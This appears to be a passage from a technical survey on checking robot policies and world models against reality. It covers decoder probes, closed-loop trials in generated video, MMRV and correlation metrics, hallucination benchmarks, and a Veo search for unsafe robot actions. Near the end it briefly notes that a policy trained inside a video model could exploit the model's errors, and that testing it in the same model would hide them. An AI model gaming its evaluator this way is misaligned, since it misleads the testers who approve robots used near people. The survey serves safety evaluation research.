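In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained a world model without a decoder on six simulated tasks, with moving distractor objects that had no effect on the task. Linear probes could read the robot and the task objects from the model's latent states with an average R² of 0.80, but scored 0.00 for the distractors. They then froze the model and trained a decoder on it. The distractors were missing from most imagined frames, consistent with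 the probe results. But in a task where the robot lifts a block, the decoder sometimes drew them in the wrong place, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to decoder hallucination.

A vase is similar to one of these distractors if the robot earns no reward for protecting it, except that the vase moves when the robot hits it. Training a model to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee that it keeps information about such objects either. In the same study, a version of Dreamer trained by reconstruction had an average R² of only 0.19 for the distractors, with scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.81 depending on the task.

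Other decoders added to finished models have similar problems. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports that pictures decoded from one such model often showed the fixed background correctly but only weakly recovered the moving objects, which matched the probe results. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the world model predicts only one frame in four, and a diffusion decoder generates the three in between to make the video smooth. If the video showed a robot's arm brushing a vase in one of those three frames, the contact would not appear in the world model's predictions.

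One possible solution, training the decoder together with the agent, can make the agent better or worse at its task. In *DINO-WM*, using the decoder's errors to train the predictor made planning worse. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that joint training helped an agent that learns its policy in imagination, perhaps because learning a policy benefits from more detail about the scene than planning does.

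### Separating the decoder's errors from the model's

Bansal and colleagues use a simple check for decoders. They compare three images of the same moment:

1. the real camera image;
2. the real image after encoding and decoding, with no prediction involved;
3. the decoded prediction.

Any difference between the first two images comes from the encoder and decoder, and any further difference between the second and third comes from the world model's prediction. In a task where an agent moves between two rooms, the first two images matched closely, but the third showed the agent stuck against a wall when the real agent had gone through the doorway, so the error came from the world model. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the second image was already blurred, so blur in the third was little evidence about the world model.

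This check can still miss the invented vase. If the vase stands in the same place in every test image, the second image will match the first even when the latent state contains nothing about the vase. To catch this, testers would have to remove the vase from the real room and see whether it also disappears from the decoded image.

Researchers can also check whether the picture contains what the agent needs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a world model for controllers that take images as input. Training penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and real images, and gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller. This makes the pictures better evidence about the controller, but possibly worse for a person looking for harm, because an object the controller ignores, such as a vase,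 counts as background.

### An experiment that would show what the choice depends on

Even a perfect decoder shows only what the latent states contain, and the agent may not use all of it. Testers need controlled interventions to find out what the agent uses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes the same kind of intervention as necessary for checking a robot's stated reasoning.

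For the robot with the box and the vase, testers would leave the camera image alone and edit the latent states that plan A is predicted to lead to. They would decode each edited state to confirm that the picture shows the intended change and nothing else. If the choice depends on the box reaching the shelf, the results should be:

| Edit to plan A's imagined future | Return of plan A | Return of plan B | Expected choice |
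|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.4 | A |
| The vase stays upright | 8.1 | 5.4 | A |
| The box never reaches the shelf | 0 | 5.4 | B |
| A random edit of the same size | Little changed | 5.4 | A |

A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences could respond to the third edit by switching to an almost identical plan, so the edit would have to apply to every plan that ends with the box on the shelf. Another complication is that MuZero averages values over a whole tree of futures, so no single branch is the future its choice depends on. When Guei and colleagues decoded its search tree in Gomoku, they also found impossible states, such as a stone placed on an occupied point.

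Testers should also try edits that leave the decoded picture unchanged. If such an edit changes the robot's choice, the choice depends on something the picture doesn't show.

DreamerV3 generates no rollouts when it acts, so the experiment would have to take place during training. Testers could edit the imagined rollouts that the policy learns from, then compare the resulting policy with one trained on unedited rollouts.

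Guei et al. and Hegde et al. decoded imagined states but did not edit them to see whether the agent would act differently. Bush et al. came closest to the full experiment. They displayed the agent's plan as arrows on a board, and when they edited its internal plan, both the arrows and the agent's route changed.

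## Trials that run the same policy in generated video and on a real robot

Testers can also run the same policy in generated video and on a real robot, then check whether it succeeds and fails in the same situations. This compares outcomes and doesn't require looking inside a network. A separate evaluator model usually generates the video, so these trials test whether a generated future matches reality, not whether the robot itself predicted that future.

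### How a policy runs inside a video model

The procedure is a loop:

1. Testers give the policy a camera image of a real scene and an instruction, such as "close the laptop".
2. The policy outputs a short burst of movement, often about a second long.
3. The video model takes the recent images and this movement, and generates the frames that the robot's cameras would record.
4. The policy receives the latest generated frame and chooses its next burst of movement.
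5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out. A person, or a model that can interpret both images and text, then judges whether the robot completed the task.

Engineers call running a policy in generated video a closed loop, because each generated frame affects the next action. An error in the video can therefore change the robot's behaviour. If a vase disappears from the generated frames, a policy that would have steered around it may drive through the spot where it stood, and the video will show no damage.

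Some testers instead replay a fixed list of actions, usually recorded on a real robot, and never show the policy the generated frames. This open-loop method is easier, but the recorded actions contain clues about what really happened. For example, a robot that has dropped a cup often reaches for it again. The method also requires running the policy on the robot first, so testers can't use it to find problems before the first real trial.

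### What counts as agreement

*No Free Checker* defines the strictest standard, outcome preservation, which requires each generated rollout to succeed or fail as the real one would. Equal overall success rates are weaker evidence. For example, if a robot succeeds in only the first five of ten scenes, and the video shows it succeeding in only the last five, both success rates are 50% but every outcome in the video is wrong.

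Generated video can't be expected to match the real outcome in every trial, because the same policy on a real robot can succeed in one trial and fail in the next. If a policy succeeds half the time from a given starting position, two real trials from that position would have the same outcome only half the time.

Most studies compare success rates across several policies. They often report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the real and predicted rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They may also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the video misorders the policies. For each policy, testers find the other policies that the video places on the wrong side of it and note the largest real difference in success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

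MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |realᵢ − realⱼ| × [1 if the video reverses i and j, otherwise 0] )

Here is the calculation for three invented policies:

| Policy | Real success | Success in video | Largest real gap to a policy in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | None |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.10 (to C) |
| C | 50% | 35% | 0.10 (to B) |

The video correctly ranks A first but reverses B and C, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. If A had scored 35% in the video and C 50%, the MMRV would have been 0.23, because it weights ranking errors by the gap in real success rates, which is largest between the best policy and the worst.

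The correlation in the table is 0.84, so this video model scores well on both measures even though the success rates in its videos are 15 to 30 percentage points too low. A constant error doesn't affect either measure. Both are therefore fine for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether the best one is good enough to use.

### Google DeepMind's trials with Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from December 2025, is the study with the broadest test of its predictions on real robots. The Google DeepMind team ran more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot to test eight checkpoints, or variants, of a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box and putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag.

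The team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They moved the objects, changed what else was on the table, and rephrased the instructions, sometimes with spelling mistakes or in another language. For each combination, they ran the policy on the robot and in generated video that started from the same camera images. The video model generated four camera views at once, so that an object hidden from one camera could remain visible to another. People scored each eight-second episode as a success or a failure.

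The success rates predicted from generated video put the eight checkpoints in the right order and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates, but they were too low. A developer could use them to choose a checkpoint, but couldn't read its real success rate directly from the video.

The team then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They took a photograph from the overhead camera and used an image editor to make one of four changes: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. Another version of Veo generated the other camera views. To check the predictions, the team recreated the edited scenes with real objects.

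For the checkpoint that had done best in ordinary scenes, the video correctly predicted that soft toys would affect success least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. Both figures were calculated across conditions for a single policy, not across policies. They also come from very few points. With four or five, a correlation must reach at least 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so 0.86 is only suggestive.

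The team also compared five checkpoints under each kind of change. Predictions were most accurate for backgrounds and soft toys. All the checkpoints did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to tell apart. One common reason for these failures, visible in the videos but not in a success rate, was that the robot reached for a familiar object instead of the one it was told to move. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

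### A search for unsafe behaviour

The same team used Veo to look for harmful behavior that would be dangerous to provoke on a real robot. They generated pairs of images and requests, and a language model kept only those that met three conditions. The scene had to contain a hazard, the request had to be ambiguous, and the safe response had to depend on both the image and the request. They left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could reject these without a rollout.

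In one scenario, a person's hand is next to a red block, and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moves to the block and touches the hand. In another scenario, a pair of scissors lies on an open laptop, and the instruction is to close the laptop. The robot closes it without moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

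This is good evidence that generated video can reveal a real danger before anyone gets hurt. But the team reports examples without error rates, so the results don't show how often the video raises a false alarm or misses a danger. Recreating only the scenes that looked unsafe can't reveal missed dangers. Suppose that 20 of 100 scenes are really dangerous, and that 15 scenes look unsafe in the video, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Testers who stage those 15 scenes will confirm 80% of the warnings, but they won't find the other eight dangerous scenes. To estimate how many dangers the video missed, they would also have to stage a sample of the scenes that looked safe.

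The videos also don't show why the robot touched the hand. To find out whether the policy was responding to the hand, testers could remove the hand from the first image and check whether the gripper takes the same path.

### Predicting failure from an edited image

Generating a whole future may not be necessary to find conditions in which a robot will fail. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe RoboART, a method that generates only the first image of an episode. It works as follows:

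1. An image editor changes a photograph of the robot's workspace, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person beside the table. Another model discards edits that don't match the request.
2. The policy processes the edited image, and RoboART records the numbers that represent the image inside the policy.
3. RoboART measures how far these numbers are from those for the most similar training images. If the distance is above a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.
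4. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of edited images that count as anomalies.

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images, because both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. If it flags 90 of 100 images edited to show a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

More than 500 real trials tested RoboART's predictions for two policies under 12 changed conditions. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART also predicted a result that many people would have got wrong. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered the first policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference.

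Each real success rate came from only about 20 trials, and Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within the range of noise. This is more convincing for the smaller error, because chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points with 20 real trials and 100 edited images per condition.

The predictions were also useful for training. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions and trained the first policy further on them. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other backgrounds and lighting.

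RoboART takes less computation than a video rollout, but its edited image shows a situation without an outcome, so it can't distinguish a robot that stops short of the block from one that hits a hand. It also can't detect changes that leave the image the same, such as a heavier object. A policy doesn't always fail when the image is unfamiliar. When Majumdar and colleagues ran the anomaly detector on photographs of the real changed scenes, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, although they had fewer photographs than edited images.

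### WorldGym and the policy that looked better in video

A video model may be accurate only for the policies it learned from. Quevedo, Liang and Yang tested this in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), using the first version of a system now known as WorldGym. They had trained their video model partly on recordings of OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy. They then ran OpenVLA both in generated video and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality. The language model GPT-4o judged the generated videos.

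They ran 32 episodes for each of four groups of tasks. To create unfamiliar policies, they added increasing amounts of random noise to OpenVLA:

| Policy | Tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With a little noise | All | 9% | 50% |
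| With more noise | All | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | All | 0% | 12% |

Scores from the generated video were too low for the familiar policy on every group of tasks and too high for all the noisy policies. GPT-4o, which judged the videos, was probably not the main reason for the low scores, because it recognised 95% of the successes in recordings from the simulator.

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the video ranked the noisy policies correctly. It also ranked the four task groups correctly for OpenVLA. But comparing the two halves of the table shows that it ranked OpenVLA and the slightly noisy policy in the wrong order. OpenVLA averages 67% across the four groups in the simulator and 42% in video, while the slightly noisy policy scores 9% in the simulator and 50% in video. A tester choosing between them by video score would therefore have picked the policy that fails about nine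 times in ten in the simulator. For OpenVLA and the three noisy policies together, the MMRV is 0.29.

Such a reversal is a case of model exploitation. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, so chance may have contributed to the reversal, but chance doesn't easily explain an overestimate of 41 points.

The later version, *WorldGym* (2026), used policies for real robots. Three policies attempted 17 tasks, with ten starting images for each task, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeats the test with five other video models. The real success rates came from earlier experiments by other researchers, so the test can't show whether individual attempts in generated video and on a real robot had the same outcome.

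*WorldGym* reports that success rates in video correlate highly with real ones and that the rankings hold across policies of different sizes and stages of training. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78. Because a test needs only one starting image, the researchers could also easily try new scenes, and they found that the policies had trouble distinguishing the shapes of objects. The video model still had difficulty generating realistic contact between objects, and most household accidents happen through contact.

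### WEAVER, PiL-World and the cost of calibration

Real recordings from the robot under test can make an evaluator much more accurate. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy and a further-trained version of it on five tasks, including putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. They ran 20 trials per task and replayed the recorded actions in their video model, so the test was open-loop. People judged whether each generated video showed success.

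Video models trained only on a large public collection of robot recordings mostly underestimated the policies' performance. Jain and colleagues then trained WEAVER further on 50 real attempts at each task, after which its results had a correlation of 0.87 with real success. In the pouring task, only this version showed beans scattering across the table, as they did with the real robot. But the further training required 250 real attempts in total, all from one of the two policies being tested.

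*PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of policy in a closed loop, using a two-armed robot that had to sort cubes, stack bowls and stack blocks. Real and generated runs started from the same images, with 154 starting points in total, and three people judged each run. The policy had learned only from successful demonstrations, but the video model had also learned from failures.

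| Task | Starting points | Real success | PiL-World | Ctrl-World, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 60 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 54 | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

PiL-World's estimates of the policy's success rate were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 63.2 for Ctrl-World. Both models underestimated the success rate on every task. Across several checkpoints, PiL-World's estimates correlated with the real success rates at 0.94.

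Ma and colleagues also asked the judges to mark when each video first showed something clearly impossible, such as an object vanishing. In the block-stacking videos, this happened on average 43% of the way through, yet the estimated success rate was within 17 percentage points of the real one. Videos can therefore give a fairly accurate overall success rate even if they stop being believable before the halfway point, but a tester who wants to know how a tower of blocks falls can't rely on the second half.

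### Why some correlations are close to 1

Several newer studies report even higher correlations:

| Source | What was compared | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* | Eight policies, 4,188 generated rollouts | 0.989 |
| Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* | Eight policies, 1,450 generated rollouts | 0.95 |
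| *ProWorld* (2026) | Twelve combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |

The first three studies use real results from RoboArena, a project in which people compare general-purpose policies on physical robots. Each study averages over many scenes before calculating the correlation, so errors in individual scenes can cancel out. A correlation across six or eight such averages can therefore be much higher than one across the 51 combinations of policy and task in WorldGym, even if the video is no more accurate. The first study also replays recorded actions instead of letting the policy respond to the video.

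A wide spread of policies raises the correlation too. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tests four checkpoints from the beginning to the end of a policy's training, on tasks that involve opening and closing:

| Checkpoint | Real success | Success in video |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Second | 63.0% | 55.6% |
| Third | 79.7% | 58.3% |
| Latest | 87.1% | 69.4% |

The generated video ranks the checkpoints in the right order, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation is 0.99. But much of this agreement comes from the earliest checkpoint, which is so bad that almost any evaluator would rank it last. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.85. The second and third checkpoints are 17 points apart on the real robot but less than 3 points apart in the video, so a tester would need many generated rollouts to tell them apart. Developers close to releasing a robot usually have to choose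 between good policies, which are harder to rank than a good policy and a bad one.

### What underrating and overrating mean for a safety decision

In the same table, the video overrates the worst checkpoint and underrates the other three. *ProWorld* shows a similar pattern. The line that best fits its results is

success in video = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time on the real robot would score about 19% in the generated video, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. Before the video model's developers added failed attempts to its training data, the weaker policy would have scored 26%. Weak policies also scored too high in the baseline video models in *DreamTrue*.

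Overrating is the more obvious danger, because it can lead testers to approve a policy that isn't ready. Suppose a laboratory lets a policy run near people only if it succeeds in at least 45% of generated episodes. The slightly noisy version of OpenVLA would pass with 50%, although it succeeds only 9% of the time in the simulator. Underrating usually wastes time. If the threshold were 60%, the third checkpoint in *Inertial Video World Models* would fail with 58.3%, even though it actually succeeds in almost 80% of trials. Its developers might spend weeks fixing faults that exist only in the video.

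An evaluator that underestimates how often a policy succeeds can also underestimate the harm it causes, so its errors are on the safe side only if failure and harm occur together. In the earlier example, the robot breaks the vase on its way to the shelf. If the video wrongly shows the robot dropping the box at the start, the robot gets a low score for success, but the video shows no breakage because the robot never reaches the vase.

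Testers could use *ProWorld*'s line to convert a score in the video into an estimate of real success, but only if the new policy resembles the old ones. In the WorldGym experiment, OpenVLA scored 56% in the video and 72% in the simulator, while the noisy policy scored 50% in the video and 9% in the simulator. Testers who saw only the video scores could not have known that they needed such different corrections.

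### What companies have published about driving

Generated tests are well suited to self-driving cars. Serious hazards are rare on real roads and unsafe to reproduce, and test tracks can't match the complexity of traffic (James, 2025). In December 2025, the British company Wayve launched GAIA-3, a generative world model for evaluating its driving systems.

The published evidence on GAIA-3's accuracy is much more limited than the evidence from robot arms. The news site EVMagz reports that, in early internal tests, performance in GAIA-3 was closer to results from real driving. This suggests that Wayve compared the model with real outcomes, but outsiders can't judge the claim without knowing how many driving policies the company tested, how many drives it compared and how large the errors were. It is not yet known whether models like GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation. Wayve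 and the University of Warwick are studying this in DriveSafeSim, a project with UK government funding.

Waymo (2026) presents a similar model that can generate rare and complex situations, such as an SUV making a U-turn and a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane. These examples show the range of scenes the model can produce, but a realistic scene can still end differently from how it would on a real road.

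Validation is also harder for driving. A laboratory can use props to stage a hand beside a red block, but it can't stage hundreds of high-speed collisions. Developers can compare generated and real outcomes for ordinary traffic and a limited set of staged hazards, but they must then assume that the accuracy carries over to accidents. The results from the noisy robot policies suggest that accuracy in familiar situations is weak evidence for that assumption.

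### How far the agreement extends

The trials with Veo lasted eight seconds, which is enough to pick up a block but not to clear a table. Longer videos are difficult because the video model normally learns from real frames but has to continue from its own imperfect ones. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. They reduced this problem by also training the model on its own generated videos. *ProWorld* reports usable closed-loop rollouts for tasks that often take more than half a minute, and WEAVER's replays last up to 40 seconds. But a household robot works for hours, and a mistake such as leaving a pan on a hot stove may cause harm long afterwards.

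Results for one video model also don't carry over to another. On the same 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* had a correlation of 0.95, while two other models had 0.67 and 0.33. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares seven world models in more than 324,000 rollouts and finds that their reliability as evaluators depends on their training data, their memory and the form of their action inputs. Testers therefore have to validate the model they plan to use, and again after changing it.

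A small number of real trials can't rule out rare accidents. If a robot causes no accidents in 80 real trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as 3.7% (at the 95% confidence level). Generating a million videos removes the sampling problem but doesn't correct errors in the video model, such as never showing glass breaking. The correlations reported here also measure task success, not harm. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

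The hardest policy to evaluate in generated video is one unlike any that testers have also run on a real robot. Many of the comparisons described here used checkpoints of one policy, or policies with similar training, which tend to move in similar ways. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a video model could move very differently, because its training rewards any movement that succeeds in the generated video, including movements that exploit the model's errors. Testing it in the same video model would then repeat those errors.

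A few real trials can expose a large overestimate of a policy's success rate. If the slightly noisy version of OpenVLA succeeded half the time, as it appeared to in the generated video, it would fail five trials in a row only 3% of the time. At its 9% success rate in the simulator, it would fail all five 62% of the time. Smaller errors in the estimate take far more trials to detect, and each trial has to be safe enough to run on a real robot.

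## Benchmarks that check generated futures against recorded outcomes

Testers can also reuse recorded robot trials. They replay the recorded actions open-loop in a video model, starting from the first real image, and compare the generated video with the real one. One set of recordings can test any number of video models without further robot time. The comparison can also show which part of a generated video is wrong, because the cameras recorded where the arm and the objects went.

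### How WorldOracle scores a video

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 335 recordings of human hands and two kinds of robot. The tasks are moving fruit, hanging up towels, pouring coloured water, and opening or closing drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row, about 40% of which fail.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of three measures:

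- **Outcome.** At the end of each attempt, a language model lists what is true in the real image, for example that the banana is on the table. It then checks each statement against the generated image.
- **Position.** A program locates the arm and the handled objects in the real image, searches the generated image for matching features, and measures how far apart they are. With a clear match, an error of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, and an error of 150 pixels scores zero.
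- **Appearance.** The program compares how the arm and the objects look in the two images and ignores the background.

To validate the measures, 119 people compared pairs of generated videos with the real one. Each measure matched at least 88% of their choices.

The outcome measure is lenient because its statements also cover objects the robot never touched. If there are three pieces of fruit and the video is wrong only about the one the robot dropped, it still scores 67 for that attempt.

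### Accurate arms and inaccurate objects

Duan and colleagues tested seven models. They trained five of these further on 1,779 recordings of one robot, in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy, and got these results on new recordings of the same robot:

| Model | Overall score, first 30 seconds | Overall score, full recording | Outcome score, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
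| Cosmos 3 Nano | 54.0 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 42.1 |

All seven models scored lower on the positions of handled objects than on the position of the arm. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. In another, the arm moves almost as it did in reality, but a drawer that the robot closed stays open in the video.

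The gap makes sense because the actions specify where the arm will go, while the model has to predict the object's motion from its contact with the arm. But household accidents usually damage the object. A viewer who trusts a video because the arm moves convincingly is relying on the part that is easiest for these models to predict.

The videos also drifted further from reality as they ran longer. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 over the first 10 seconds and 63.4 over two minutes. Cosmos 3 Nano ranked second up to one minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds, so a test with only short clips would have favoured the weaker of the two for long tasks.

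GE-Sim 2.0 had some advantages in this comparison. It had already been trained on data from an earlier robot by the same manufacturer, and two of the benchmark's authors also worked on the model. On another manufacturer's robot, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Over full recordings of that robot, Cosmos 3 Nano had a better outcome score than GE-Sim 2.0, 62.9 to 49.4.

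### Why a missed grasp becomes a successful one

A likely cause is that most robot recordings show people successfully demonstrating a task. Suppose a model learns from 100 recordings in which a gripper closes near a piece of fruit and rises. In 95 of them the gripper has grasped the fruit, and in five it has missed by a few millimetres. To tell these cases apart, the model would have to detect a gap a few pixels wide. If it always shows the fruit rising, it is right 95 times out of 100.

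If testers use this model to evaluate a weak policy that misses 40 times in 100, the model is right only 60 times, and every error is a false success. This would explain why several of the video models described earlier overrated weak policies.

*DreamTrue* gives the same explanation, but adding more failures to the training data may not be enough to fix the problem. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current models struggle to learn the effects of actions even from data with added failures, because they treat actions as background information rather than as causes. The WorldOracle results are consistent with this, since all five models in the table had failed attempts in their training data.

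### Which measures of video quality are useful

Comparing outcomes takes human effort, so developers often rely on automatic measures of video quality. *GigaWorld-1* introduces a benchmark called WMBench and tests which of these measures identify good evaluators. The study took 324,000 short generated segments from models that more than 100 teams had entered in a public challenge. It joined them into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes, and people graded each episode against a real one:

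| Grade | Outcome | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | Realistic, and the movements match |
| 2 | Correct | Distorted or slightly misaligned |
| 1 | Wrong | Stable, and the arm mostly follows the actions |
| 0 | Wrong | Severely distorted |

Some measures tracked these grades closely and others were misleading:

| Automatic measure | Correlation with the grade |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
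| Perspective, lighting and overlap look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| A text description of the video matches one of the real video | 0.11 |
| An AI judge finds the contact between robot and objects realistic | −0.11 |
| The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The last result arises because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but ignores every action. The result for contact is more worrying for safety, because the AI judge's ratings of contact did not predict the human grades.

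The high correlations also need caution, because a realistic video gets a higher grade than a distorted one with the same outcome. Measures of visual quality would therefore correlate with the grade even if they were unrelated to whether the video got the outcome right. A tester who wants to know whether a video will show an accident needs the correlation with the outcome alone.

The same study measured drift over 40 seconds. Videos from general-purpose models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint shifted or objects turned into different ones. Giving one model a memory that always kept the first frame improved its videos at every stage.

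### Automated judges and reversed rankings

*GigaWorld-1* also trained an AI judge to replace the human graders. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge gave the same grade as people 87.8% of the time and was within one grade 99.2% of the time. Even a one-grade error can be serious, because it can mean that the judge marked a wrong outcome (grade 1) as correct (grade 2), or the reverse.

Judges without such training do worse. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several AI models could judge whether generated videos showed a completed task, using human labels for 468 samples. The best judge was right 74.4% of the time. Some judges reported too many successes and another reported too few, and combining them didn't cancel out the errors. Reporting too many is particularly harmful here, because the judge's false successes add to those of the video model.

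Khose and colleagues therefore also tracked individual objects. Their hallucination score adds 10 points when an object appears from nowhere, 8 when one vanishes, 5 when one jumps and 3 when one drifts away from its real position. They divide the total by the number of frames times the number of objects and cap the result at 1.

Five video generators were scored on recordings of a humanoid robot and of a two-armed kitchen robot, with lower scores being better. Cosmos Predict2 was the best on the humanoid (0.40) but the worst on the kitchen robot (0.70). HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked third on the humanoid (0.48) and first on the kitchen robot (0.60). A generator's good score on one robot is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

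These generators received a starting image and a written instruction but no actions, so a video in which the robot does the task correctly but differently from the recording can get a worse score. Khose and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts how useful a generator is for training robots. Cosmos Predict2 scored better on the humanoid than its successor, Predict2.5, and the policy trained using it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Predict2.5. But this compares only two models, and a score unrelated to usefulness would rank them correctly half the time.

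Written instructions can also cause hallucinations. If someone asks for a cup that isn't on the table, a model that always follows instructions may add one to the scene. If the request is physically impossible, the video may show objects breaking the laws of physics, and if it is unsafe, the video may show the robot causing harm. This misleads a safety tester if the harm comes from the wording of the request and the robot's actions would not have caused it. But an evaluator that receives the robot's actions should show any harm they would cause, and a model trained never to depict injuries would hide that harm from the tester.

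### Signals that warn of a hallucination

A tester who is trying out a new situation has no real video for comparison, so it would help to know from the model itself when its video is unreliable. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for such signals. They assembled MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, and trained a model with 350 million parameters that closely follows the design of Dreamer 4. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

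- **Perceptual.** The encoder and decoder already get the scene wrong before the model predicts anything. For example, they redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-marginalised.** The prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang swap the actions between different recordings and check whether the prediction error rises.
- **Scene-diverging.** Something impossible happens during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

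They then compute three signals, none of which needs labels or further training. The first decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much has changed:

round-trip error = ‖ẑ − encode(decode(ẑ))‖

If the image contains something that the encoder and decoder can't represent well, the re-encoded state will differ from the original.

The second signal, flow instability, is the average change in the model's estimate of the finished frame over the later denoising passes. Like Dreamer 4, the model generates each frame in a series of these passes, and it makes a new estimate at each one. The estimate settles quickly if the context and the action clearly determine the next frame, and keeps changing otherwise.

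The third signal, inter-seed variance, is the variance across several of the model's predictions of the same next frame, each made from different random noise.

All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the usual change in the latent state per step. A signal of 0.6 becomes 2 in a scene where the latent state usually changes by 0.3 per step, and 0.5 in a scene where it usually changes by 1.2.

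On 9,000 new sequences from familiar tasks, each signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout. They also identified which tasks the model handled badly. Here the measure is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen bad task above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Signal | Tasks where the model ignores actions | Tasks where the scene diverges |
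|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

In the right-hand column, the three signals predict divergence only about as well as the amount of motion does. This may be because a scene counts as divergent if the rollout is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame, which works well when little moves. The signals add more in the other column.

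### Closing the gaps with new recordings

Hansen and Wang argue that the model hallucinates mainly where its training data has too few examples. They first tried to improve coverage without new data. Long Atari games dominated the training set, so they sampled each task equally often instead of sampling each frame equally often. This improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on the 200 familiar tasks but made no real difference on ten new tasks, where rollouts remained about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame.

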